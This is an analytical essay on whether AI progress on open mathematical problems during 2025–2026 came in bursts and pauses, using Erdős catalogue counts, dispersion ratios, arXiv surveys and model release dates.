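# Bursts and pauses in AI progress on research mathematics, and what model releases tell us

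## What lumpy progress means, and how AI systems solve open problems

Since late 2025, AI systems have solved mathematical problems that no human had solved. Most of these systems are large language models, which are trained on text and can write out an argument in ordinary mathematical prose. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists results ranging from minor questions about divisibility to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the hypothesis that he had found working with the company's model Claude. He released the proof as code that a computer can check.

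The results have been lumpy, meaning that they have come in bursts and pauses rather than at a steady or smoothly changing rate. A burst is a short period in which far more open problems are solved than the longer-run average. A pause is a period after a burst with few or no new solutions. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* tracks one large public catalogue of problems, whose editors marked 28 existing entries as newly resolved in January 2026, 8 in February, 22 in April and 3 in June (human and AI solutions together).

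Some bunching is due to chance, since independent events at a constant rate also cluster a little. The usual measure of clustering is the dispersion ratio, the variance of the counts divided by their mean. It is about 1 for independent events at a constant rate and above 1 for clustered ones. A high ratio shows that chance alone doesn't explain the bunching, but it doesn't identify the cause.

### Open problems and the Erdős catalogue

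An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question with no known published solution. Bloom, the University of Manchester mathematician who runs the catalogue at erdosproblems.com, warns there that "open" reflects his current belief and that he may have missed a paper, as he sometimes had. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes an early exercise in which two mathematicians used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine problems on the site. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, now a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he and his friend Liam Price took to be the first fully autonomous AI solution of an open Erdős problem, number 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

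Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions in more than a thousand papers and many letters, often offering a cash prize. Bloom began collecting them in early 2023 for his own use. On 17 October 2026 the catalogue held 1,221 problems, of which Willems counts 576 as resolved: 336 proved, 139 disproved and 101 settled in other ways. Totals from different sources can differ slightly, partly because several labels, such as "falsifiable" and "decidable", fall between open and solved (Huschenbeth, 2026, *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*).

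Some Erdős problems are enormously harder than others, and nobody had seriously studied many of those at the easy end, according to Terence Tao of UCLA, who helps maintain the database and whose remarks The Decoder reported. Problem 397 turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the school mathematics olympiad. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the problems AI has solved were obscure, had been forgotten until the website revived them, and needed small changes to well-known techniques.

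Problem 1, at the other end, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different total. The first n powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) form such a set, with a largest member of 2ⁿ⁻¹. Around 1931, Erdős asked whether the largest member must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, a question he called "perhaps my first serious problem". In 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra showed that the answer is no, because for any fraction, however small, some such set has a largest member below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

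Twelve problems solved in a month could therefore be twelve neglected exercises or twelve landmark results. To avoid this ambiguity, the research group Epoch AI asked Bloom to pick the hardest and most interesting problems still open in August 2026. He chose 68, each of which would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives his rough estimate that AI had until then solved only three to five Erdős problems of that quality.

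### How an attempt runs

In the simplest case, a person types the problem into a chatbot. Price would ask for a solution, paste it into a fresh conversation with a request to check it, and repeat until a solution passed the check. He and Barreto found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problem sound easier. By 4 January 2026 they had a solution to Problem 728 for which nobody could find a precedent.

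Companies and academics automate the same routine. Liu defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything around the model: the tools it can call, its notes, its instructions, and the program that keeps it running. In Rethlas, a harness Liu describes, one agent writes a candidate proof as a chain of lemmas. A second agent reads the proof without seeing the reasoning that led to it, and lists errors and gaps. The loop stops when the list is empty. Epoch AI's harness lets a model run programs, hand tasks to subordinate agents and consult an offline store of 476,000 mathematics papers. The model works until it has a verified proof or has spent $300 or run for 72 hours. At the largest scale, a developer can assign many agents to one question, as OpenAI did in September 2026 with the equations of fluid flow.

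Whether a model solves a problem depends partly on luck. When Epoch AI ran GPT-6 Astra repeatedly on the same problems, the model solved Problem 74 in all six attempts but Problem 548 in only one of three. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a problem is too hard, so a model's reach is the set of problems it can solve with realistic budgets and repeated attempts. The closest thing to a measurement of reach is a sweep, a systematic run of one AI system over a whole list of open problems. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported a sweep of 700 of Bloom's entries. The system solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

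A candidate proof then needs checking. Experts can do this by reading it. Nine mathematicians read the proof that made AI mathematics famous, an OpenAI model's May 2026 disproof of the unit distance conjecture (Problem 90), which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. But models now write proofs faster than experts can read them. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once in October 2026, and according to Liu, about half were unverified. Within days, the company had withdrawn three for a sign error and revised fourteen.

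The alternative is Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a mathematical proof step by step. A person or an AI model writes the definitions, the claim and every inference as code, and a small core program called the kernel accepts or rejects the result. Readers then need to trust only that the short formal claim matches the original question, rather than trust a long argument. Epoch AI's checker helps ensure this match by comparing the claim in each submission with a trusted copy. It also rejects any extra assumptions and replays the entire proof through the kernel.

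Formalizing a proof in Lean can take an enormous amount of work. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages of prose but 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it cited a deep theorem that was missing from Lean's standard library and had to be formalized from scratch. A model may therefore produce the right idea and still fail a test that accepts only Lean.

### Releases, generations and elicitation

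A model's public release is the date when people outside the developer can first use it. Until then, it is an internal model. In the first months of 2026 the distinction hardly mattered, because most new Erdős solutions came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public chatbots. This surprised Bloom, given how much attention the companies were paying to his site. Then an internal OpenAI model produced the unit distance result, and on 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, whose results all came from an internal version of Astra.

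AI systems can solve a problem this month that they failed to solve last month for two different reasons. One is a new model generation, meaning a newly trained model clearly stronger than its predecessor. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt each at Bloom's 68 hard problems under the same conditions. OpenAI's pre-release GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none.

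The other is better elicitation: the prompts, tools, agent setups and spending that draw out what a model can already do. Barreto and Price's wording trick is one example, and a harness is another. Liu reports that on a question about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro on its own produced a wrong proof, while GPT-5.5 inside the Rethlas harness produced a correct one in 44 minutes. That comparison rests on a few case studies that the harness's own developers selected, so it shows that elicitation can matter, but not how often.

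### Capability, output and disclosure

"Progress" can mean three things here. Capability is what a model could solve if someone asked. Output is what people have actually used it to solve. Disclosure is what they have published, and when. Any one of these can advance in bursts while the others advance steadily.

OpenAI's work in autumn 2026 shows that results can be published weeks after they are obtained. The company began training a new internal model on 28 August. By 21 September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, it reported that more than 100 long-standing problems had been resolved, but it did not publish the solutions. It had meanwhile asked AGMAI, an independent group of nine mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study, for advice on the release. OpenAI released the manuscripts on 6 October with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Dating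 the work by its publication would therefore place in October a good deal of work done in September.

An invented example makes the point with round numbers. Two laboratories each solve 60 problems in a year.

| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A: problems newly within reach | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Laboratory A: problems solved | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Laboratory A: solutions published | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
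| Laboratory B: problems newly within reach | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Laboratory B: problems solved | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Laboratory B: solutions published | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Laboratory A's models improve steadily, but its staff run a sweep only in June and December and publish whatever they find immediately. Laboratory B trains one much stronger model in January, solves everything within its reach that month, and then publishes 15 solutions a quarter because its checkers can't read more. The dispersion ratio of the published counts is 15 for A and 0 for B, while the ratio for problems newly within reach is 0 for A and 45 for B. An outsider who saw only the published counts would wrongly conclude that A's models improve in bursts and B's improve steadily.

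Outsiders usually have only the published counts, so they don't know how many attempts were made. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not". A month with no announced successes could have had a thousand failed attempts or none.

### Four explanations for a pause

There are four competing explanations for a pause of some weeks after a burst, and they lead to different expectations about what comes next.

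Perhaps current models have already solved the problems within their reach, and the remaining ones are harder. If so, running the same model on the same list again should produce few new solutions, even if more money is spent, while a comparable list that nobody has tried should still yield solutions at about the old rate. Epoch AI's results with GPT-6 Astra fit the first prediction. The model solved five hard problems at least once, but Epoch AI completed 172 attempts on 56 others without getting a solution.

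Another possible explanation is that the field is waiting for a new model. If so, the current models are stuck, but several problems should be solved soon after people start using a stronger one. Since developers use their models before they release them, that burst may come before the public release. Exhaustion alone doesn't imply such a burst. If the remaining problems are far harder than the solved ones, the next model will solve few of them, and the pause will continue after it arrives.

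Progress may also pause because nobody is trying hard. Hobbyists may lose interest, or a company may use its computers for something else. Some people are certainly leaving. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying once AI began to solve them, and Tao has stepped back from the site's community. If so, the chance of success per attempt has not changed, and last month's model would solve more problems as soon as someone paid for the attempts. A little evidence suggests that effort alone produces results. Epoch AI's standard run solved two problems for roughly $20,000. Further attempts solved three more, but at a much higher cost per problem, bringing the total bill to over $220,000.

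The fourth and last explanation is that the results exist but are unpublished. If so, the pause should end with a batch of results, probably spread over many fields, and it can end without a new model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people or machines had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 hard problems by 29 October 2026, and that many of those solutions arrived together in OpenAI's October release. But a new model produced that batch, so it fits the second explanation as well as the fourth, and we can't tell from the publication date which is right.

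More than one of the four explanations can be true at once. The most informative single experiment would be to run the old model on the old problems again, with a stated budget and every failure reported. New solutions would suggest that too little effort had been made before. If there were none, that would suggest the model had already solved what it could, but we still wouldn't know how much a stronger model could do or what unpublished results the companies already have.

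## The record of solved problems from 2025 to December 2026

The longest month-by-month record covers the Erdős problems. Willems compares successive saved copies of the catalogue's database and counts the existing entries whose status changed to resolved. A separate count covers entries that already had a solution when they were added.

| Month | Existing problems newly marked resolved | New entries that already had a solution |
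|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 28 | 7 |
| November 2025 | 3 | 0 |
| December 2025 | 21 | 9 |
| January 2026 | 28 | 8 |
| February 2026 | 8 | 0 |
| March 2026 | 8 | 1 |
| April 2026 | 22 | 11 |
| May 2026 | 19 | 0 |
| June 2026 | 3 | 0 |
| July 2026 | 12 | 0 |
| August 2026 | 5 | 0 |
| September 2026 | 14 | 1 |

The middle column adds up to 171 problems in twelve months, counting human solutions, AI solutions and rediscovered old papers together. The dates show when the database changed, which can be weeks after somebody found the proof. The editors withdrew the resolved label from three problems in October 2025 and from three more in December.

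The catalogue listed 640 open problems in its first saved copy, from September 2025, and 645 on 17 October 2026. The number did not fall, because the catalogue grew by 229 entries between those dates. The problems still open may be harder on average.

### What filled the peaks

Many of the 28 "solutions" of October 2025 were papers that already existed. Mathematicians were using GPT-5 to search the literature, and Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced on social media that the model had found solutions to previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that the model had found published papers that he himself hadn't known about, and Weil deleted the post. The nine lost solutions that Scientific American describes took good searching to find but included no new proofs. They would make up about a third of the month's count if the editors entered them all that month.

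The peak in December and January includes new proofs. According to Liu, GPT-5.2 Pro wrote proofs of several Erdős problems, and Harmonic's system Aristotle translated them into Lean. Rediscovered papers probably also added to the peak. Google DeepMind's sweep found nine forgotten solutions and four new ones, which could account for 13 of January's 28 changes.

The April and May peak is harder to explain, because Willems's data don't show who or what solved each problem. One possible contributor is a Google DeepMind agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before August 2026, it solved nine of the 353 open Erdős problems in a public collection of Lean statements, for a few hundred dollars per problem. If all nine solutions came in April or all came in May, they would make up almost half of that month's count. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture on 20 May, the most important AI result of the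 spring, added at most one to May's count of 19.

The count for August was five. Up to three of those may come from a single announcement, because the ten advances that OpenAI published on August 1 included solutions to three more Erdős problems, according to Quanta Magazine.

The editors marked 13 of September's 14 problems as solved in the first nine days of the month, and the last, Problem 547, on 18 September. They then marked none until at least 17 October. OpenAI's release of 6 October included solutions to several of the hardest problems in the catalogue, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) suggests that day may have been the biggest in the history of mathematics. It falls in the emptiest stretch of the Erdős series because the database had not yet caught up.

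### How much chance can explain

If solutions arrived independently and at a constant rate, the monthly counts would follow a Poisson distribution. The twelve counts have a mean of 171/12 = 14.25, and their squared distances from that mean add up to 928.25. Dividing by 11 (one less than the number of months, the usual correction for a small sample) gives a variance of about 84.4. The dispersion ratio, which is the variance divided by the mean, is 84.4/14.25, or about 5.9. A Poisson process would give about 1.

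A Poisson process would produce a ratio that high over twelve months about once in a billion tries. Leaving out October 2025, which had many literature finds, lowers the ratio only to 5.6. So the series did not come from independent events occurring at a constant rate.

The dispersion ratio doesn't show which half of the assumption is wrong. The events may not be independent. If solutions arrive in batches of six, because someone runs a sweep or an editor works through a backlog, and the batches arrive at random at a constant average rate of 2.4 a month, the ratio would be about 6. That would match the observed clustering even if no model improved during the year. Alternatively, the rate may have changed because of new models, more attempts or less interest.

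The series is also a poor gauge of capability. The quarterly total fell from 52 in October–December 2025 to 44 in each of the next two quarters and 31 in July–September 2026, even though AI systems were solving much more famous problems by then than they had in the winter.

Grouping the months into quarters also removes most of the bunching. The dispersion ratio of the four quarterly totals is about 1.8, and a constant-rate process would produce at least that much variation about 15% of the time. Four totals are weak evidence, and batches of six could also produce a result like this by chance. But the visible bursts and pauses in the Erdős series last weeks rather than quarters.

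### Counts beyond the Erdős catalogue

VibeMathed is a public database of open problems that AI has solved or helped to solve, in any branch of mathematics. Its editors choose the best-known results by hand, import full solutions of Erdős problems from a list that Tao maintains, and review submissions from readers. Every entry must cite a primary source. The first result in it dates from 20 July 2025, and the running total then grew as follows:

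| Date | Total results | New results per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 14 | |
| End of March 2026 | 66 | 17 |
| Mid-2026 | 258 | 64 |
| 9 August 2026 | 510 | about 190 |

These figures rise steeply while the Erdős series falls. But the site seems to have gone online only around 20 July 2026, so its editors had to reconstruct most of the earlier record. One reader objected that this could exaggerate the acceleration. A solution found in July can be submitted the same day, while a minor result from February may have been forgotten. Defenders of the data answer that tracking is complete from November 2025 onwards. That is believable for the Erdős entries, which Tao's list recorded as they appeared, but less so for obscure results from elsewhere.

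In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) collected all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026. They had a language model read each paper for statements about AI use and support every answer with a verbatim quotation. They counted the use as substantive if AI had helped to construct a proof, formulate a problem, check or formalize an argument, or do similar research work. Correcting the English or writing code did not count.

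| | March | April | May | June | July | 1–20 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with substantive AI use | 73 | 110 | 174 | 253 | 470 | 632 |

Jin and colleagues applied one procedure to the whole period, so backfilling can't affect their figures. Their monthly rate in July and August was about 3.7 times their April–June rate, compared with about three times in VibeMathed. Since the rise in VibeMathed is no steeper than in a dataset without backfilling, backfilling is unlikely to explain most of the summer rise.

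The papers have a different weakness: authors have to disclose that they used AI. If people became more willing to admit it over the summer, the count would rise even with no change in what they did. A paper that used AI also need not have solved anything. Jin and colleagues found 717 records of named open problems in these papers, and the language model labelled 510 of them as fully resolved on the strength of the authors' own descriptions. (That this equals the VibeMathed total is a coincidence.)

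The dispersion ratio for the five complete months, March to July, is about 115, some twenty times the ratio for the Erdős series, yet the number of papers never fell from one month to the next. Smooth growth produces a high ratio just as bursts and pauses do, so a high ratio alone doesn't prove that progress came in bursts. Growth doesn't explain the ratio for the Erdős counts, which show no upward trend.

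### Famous problems and the human baseline

Both counts give a forgotten exercise the same weight as a great conjecture. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) avoids this by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. djbinder is the pseudonym of Damon Binder, who studies AI risk at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were solved in the six months before the analysis appeared on 2 December 2026. The previous record for a whole year was four, and fewer than 32 were solved in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined.

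Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes figures for the longer list, the top 300 problems. In 2026, 95 of them were resolved, 88 by AI systems or people working with them and seven by people alone. The share resolved is close to a third in both lists, although the periods differ a little, so a problem's fame made little difference to whether it was resolved. By djbinder's count, only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

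To judge how unusual 32 in six months is, we need to know how fast people used to solve such problems. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) covers 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, 60 of them solved and 84 still open. Its simplest model assumes that every open conjecture has the same chance of being solved each year, however long it has been open. Hisano and Sornette found that a rate of 1% a year, or an average wait of a century, fitted the data tolerably, and they could not reject it.

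They did not claim to have confirmed it either. The numbers of mathematicians and conjectures have both grown over the centuries, which hides the underlying distribution of waiting times. Conjectures settled within a few years rarely become famous, so the list probably omits many of them. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal made a similar estimate for the research group AI Impacts and obtained a half-life of 117 years, or about 0.6% a year. This is weaker support than it looks, because those conjectures also came from Wikipedia and the same kinds of bias apply.

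djbinder's figures allow a better check, since they rest on a different list. Fewer than 32 solutions in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 works out at no more than about 0.9 a year for 100 problems, in good agreement with the 1% rate. Even the record year of four needs no special explanation. If solutions arrived at random at 0.9 a year, a stretch of 34 years would contain at least one year with four or more about a third of the time. Before AI, then, the rate at which people solved famous problems looks roughly steady, with about as much bunching as chance would give.

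If humans solve 1% of open problems a year, the expected number of solutions from 100 problems in six months is 0.5. The actual number was 32. No plausible error in the baseline explains that difference, since even a human rate of 3% a year would raise the expected number to only 1.5.

The figure of 32 is limited evidence about lumpiness, though, because it is a six-month total. It would be the same whether all the solutions came on one day or at a steady five or so a month. There is reason to suspect large batches. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI's October release contained apparent proofs of 90 of the 500 problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a separate ranking that language models produced by comparing the importance of problems in pairs. The two lists may differ, since how often papers mention a problem depends partly on how many papers its field produces.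 But if they overlap much, a good part of djbinder's six-month total became public on the day of that release.

Solutions to famous problems are also not always independent. Liu reports that the method used to prove the Riemann hypothesis extends to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a broader statement about a family of related functions. A ranking that lists the two separately would count what is largely one idea twice.

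### The main results by date

Liu keeps a dated list of results that received public attention. Alberto (2026), who writes an AI newsletter, covers July in more detail. The dates below are announcement dates.

| 2026 | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Unit distance conjecture (1946) | An internal OpenAI model disproved it |
| 10 July | Cycle double cover conjecture: whether closed loops can cover every link of a suitable network exactly twice | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a public model, proved it |
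| 20 July | Jacobian conjecture, on when a system of polynomial equations can be inverted | Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample in three dimensions |
| 23 July | Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, on sending each load through a network along a single path | Dmitry Rybin announced that it is false |
| 30 July | Maxwell's conjecture, on the points where the forces from electric charges cancel | Philip Marathon announced that it is false |
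| 1 August | Ten problems, including whether permutations of finite sets can approximate every group | An internal version of OpenAI's Astra resolved or advanced all ten |
| 12 August | Hadamard matrices: square grids of +1 and −1 in which all rows are perpendicular | Alpöge and two colleagues, with Claude, found all twelve missing sizes below 2000 |
| 23 August | Whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure (1947) | Alpöge, with an internal version of Claude, constructed one |
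| 8 September | Equations of fluid flow with an outside force | OpenAI's agents proved that the speed can become infinite |
| 6 October | 372 problems from most areas of mathematics | OpenAI published the output of an internal model |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge proved it with Claude |
| 20 November | Equations of fluid flow with no outside force | Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge proved, with heavy use of AI, that the speed can become infinite |
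| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem | Anthropic published a proof |
| 4 December | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, on whether a space can match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly | An internal OpenAI model disproved it |

The date for VP ≠ VNP comes from Herbst's *167 Years, Then a Week* (2026), and the last entry in the table comes from GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The table is selective and leaves out many results, especially from the autumn. Two results in the October release would have led the news in any earlier year. One showed that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The other showed that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the primes are spaced, all have real part at most 7/8.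 The Riemann hypothesis is that the nontrivial zeros all have real part exactly 1/2, and Alpöge's proof of it followed six weeks later.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems. Mathematicians had solved one by the start of 2026, and then proofs answering two more appeared on 20 November, an extreme cluster. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes the announcement of the Riemann proof as four pages on Alpöge's personal website and an archive of 17 million lines of Lean. The other proof is about fluid flow. Alpöge contributed to both, so they should not be treated as independent events.

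VibeMathed gives a rough measure of how the level of the solved problems rose. It scores each problem from 0 to 100 for how much mathematicians cared about it before it was solved, with the Riemann hypothesis fixed at 100 and a typical Erdős problem at 10. The unit distance conjecture scored 40, the cycle double cover conjecture 55 and the Jacobian conjecture 65. The scale measures importance, which can differ from difficulty. Liu points out that experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case of the Jacobian conjecture, which the counterexample leaves open.

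A rising best score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the highest entry in a database tends to rise as the database grows, even when the typical entry stays the same. djbinder's count is more convincing here because it measures how many of a fixed set of famous problems were solved.

### Whether the pauses appear elsewhere

The Erdős series has five slumps: November 2025, February and March 2026, June, August, and the weeks after 18 September. If AI mathematics as a whole had paused each time, other records should show the same pauses.

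VibeMathed has only 14 results for all of 2025, so it offers almost nothing to compare with the first slump. AI was not yet solving enough problems for a bad month to stand out. The fall from 28 to 3 may mean only that people had finished entering the October literature finds.

February and March are also hard to judge, since the VibeMathed figures give only a quarterly total, 52. In a February test of AI models called First Proof, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research. Liu reports that an internal OpenAI model produced correct solutions to about five of them, and that Aletheia, the Google DeepMind system which had been run on the Erdős problems, had six accepted by a majority of its assessors. So a developer's models could do useful research mathematics in a month when the editors of the Erdős catalogue marked only eight problems as resolved. The test measured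 ability on chosen problems, so it doesn't show whether people were solving open problems at the usual rate.

In June, the Erdős count dropped from 19 to 3, and no result in the table falls between 20 May and 10 July, a gap of 51 days. Alberto describes this period as two months in which mathematicians slowly digested the unit distance result. Yet the number of papers with substantive AI use rose from 174 in May to 253 in June. Over the whole study, combinatorics, the field of many Erdős problems, had more such papers than any other field.

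I would be cautious about concluding from the paper counts that the June pause was peculiar to the Erdős list and the headlines, because papers take varying amounts of time to write. If one mathematician writes up a proof in a week and another takes two months, June's papers include work from April, May and June, and a pause of a few weeks would not show up in the counts. The counts rule out a long halt in the spring or summer of 2026, but not a slow June.

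Progress continued in August, although the month had only five solved Erdős problems. OpenAI's ten advances came first, followed by the results on Hadamard matrices and the six-sphere. More papers with substantive AI use appeared in the first 20 days of August than in all of July. The gap after 18 September was even less of a pause, since it includes the October release.

Difficulty seems to have risen while the count fell, at least for August. In January, a typical AI solution to an Erdős problem was a minor result by known methods. By August, OpenAI was presenting three Erdős solutions alongside a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which VibeMathed scores at 45. The five problems solved in August, though of mixed quality, may well represent more mathematics than the 28 solved in January.

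AI kept solving easy problems after it began solving hard ones. In late November, days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers set their AI agents to work on Left to Solve, a website listing more than 50,000 open problems, most of them small. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *全球AI数学大会战！48小时攻破2400道难题，幕后竟是18岁少年* (2026), they solved 2,400 problems in 48 hours. Techno | Phil | oSoph gives a lower figure, about two thousand in a few weeks. Either number is more than ten times what the Erdős catalogue recorded in a year. A monthly count of solved problems can rise or fall that much depending on which list people choose to work on.

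## What release and announcement dates do and do not show

The obvious explanation for the peaks in the Erdős series is that each followed the launch of a better model. The Indian news site Storyboard18 made this connection as early as January 2026, when it reported that several Erdős problems had moved from "open" to "solved" in recent weeks and that OpenAI's latest models seemed to be improving at advanced mathematics. If bursts do follow releases, a forecaster could predict much of their timing from a calendar of launches.

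A model's launch date doesn't show when the developer began using it, and an announcement date doesn't show when somebody found the solution.

### Counts before and after each release

OpenAI's launches are the easiest to compare with the Erdős counts. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025. GPT-5.6 was public by 10 July 2026, when one version of it proved the cycle double cover conjecture. It may have come out in June, so the table allows for both months. GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September.

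| Release | Problems marked resolved in the month before | In the month of release | In the month after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 3 | 21 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6, if June 2026 | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6, if July 2026 | 3 | 12 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 5 | 14 | 0 (to 17 October) |

The release of GPT-5.2 is the best evidence for the theory. The count rose sevenfold that month, and there are also direct accounts of the model's role. Barreto and Price described how they got it to solve Problem 728, and Liu credits GPT-5.2 Pro with several other proofs. But the jump is less impressive than it looks, because the peak includes rediscovered papers and the November count was unusually low.

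GPT-5.6 may have launched in late June or early July, so we can't tell whether its release coincided with a fall or a rise. The monthly count fell from 19 to 3 in June, then rose fourfold in July.

Astra's exact launch date is known, but it is unclear whether most of September's changes to the Erdős database came before or after it. OpenAI gave Astra first to organisations in a restricted programme, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Erdős editors made 13 of September's 14 changes in the first nine days of the month. Willems compares the 30 days before and after a launch, but gives a range for each window because the saved copies of the database can be more than a week apart. The 30 days after Astra's launch certainly include Problem 547, which the editors marked on 18 September,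 and anywhere from none to all of the other 13 changes. The launch therefore came either just before a small burst or just after one. Even if most of the 13 changes came after the launch, few people had had Astra long enough to solve a problem, get the proof checked and see the entry updated.

OpenAI launched two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. The editors marked no problems as resolved in the next 25 days. This pause does not show that the new models stopped progress, and a rise in the count after a release calls for the same caution.

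October 2025 is a clear exception to the theory. That month's count of 28 ties the highest in the series, but GPT-5, the model responsible for many of the entries, had been out since August. The change was that mathematicians were now using it to search the literature. The peak in April and May is harder to match to a release. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both came out at some point between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6, so one of them may well have preceded the peak, but one may just as well have preceded the slump in February and March.

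Anthropic's and Google's models add little to the comparison. Adamczewski and Bloom record that Alpöge presented the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on 19 July and credited Claude Fable 5. Alpöge works for Anthropic, so this shows that the model existed, but not that outsiders could use it. Outsiders could use it by 3 September, when Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, compared Astra's price with those of Fable 5 and 5.1. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November, after the Erdős series ends. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine solutions Google DeepMind's agent found with Gemini 3.1 Pro were to formal statements covering only seven Erdős problems, four of which it settled unambiguously. The date when the database recorded a solution also doesn't show how long the model had been available.

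### How often a match would arise by chance

Developers release models so often that almost any date falls shortly after a launch. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together had at least ten launches between December 2025 and November 2026, or about one every 33 days: GPT-5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna (counted as one launch), Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Suppose that major releases arrive at random, once every 30 days on average. The Poisson probability of having no release in a given 30-day window is then e⁻¹, or about 37%. A burst with no connection to any model would therefore still have about a 63% chance of coming in the 30 days after a release.

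The Erdős series has three large peaks, in October 2025, December–January and April–May. A randomly timed peak would have a 63% chance of a launch in the preceding 30 days, so all three would have one about a quarter of the time (0.63³ = 0.25). It would take seven peaks, all soon after a launch, to bring that probability below 5%. There are only three, and the October peak did not come soon after a launch.

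The 63% also depends on how releases are spaced. If developers launched a model every 30 days, every day would have a release in the preceding 30, and a match would not be evidence of anything. If companies respond to each other, so that releases come in pairs and the pairs arrive at random every 60 days on average, the figure drops to 39%. The real pattern is probably somewhere between these two.

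The larger problem is that people can adjust the theory after the fact. They can credit the public model for a burst in the 30 days after a launch, and the developer's internal use of the model for a burst in the 30 days before. The record shows that both explanations are sometimes right, but together they allow a 60-day window, and 86% of such windows contain at least one release. The theory would therefore fit 86% of randomly timed bursts, so another burst that fits adds little support.

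A fairer test would fix the window for each release in advance and compare the rate of solutions inside the windows with the rate outside them. One could then repeatedly shift all the release dates by the same random number of days and see how often the shifted dates fit as well as the real ones. Twelve monthly counts are too few and too coarse for this. Even a positive result would leave the cause open, because people try more problems when they have a new model.

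### Results that came before the release

Several of the most important results came from models that nobody outside the developer could use. One was OpenAI's entry in the February test. At least a couple of the test's ten problems had been open for years before the mathematicians who set them found solutions, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). The disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May also came from an internal model. OpenAI described it as a new general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics, and said staff were evaluating it on a collection of Erdős problems. The date of that result therefore depended on when OpenAI ran the evaluation.

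The ten advances of 1 August came from an internal version of Astra, 33 days before the model's launch. In early September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that Astra, "a new model released this week", had generated new results in group theory, coding theory, lattice cryptography and several other fields. Those are the fields of the ten advances, so the article was probably describing results that had been public for a month. A reader who dated the results from the article would wrongly place the burst in the week of the launch.

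The launch date had little to do with mathematics. OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing after it found that Astra might be able to discover and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems. Without that finding, the gap between results and release would presumably have been shorter, but the model's mathematical ability would have been the same.

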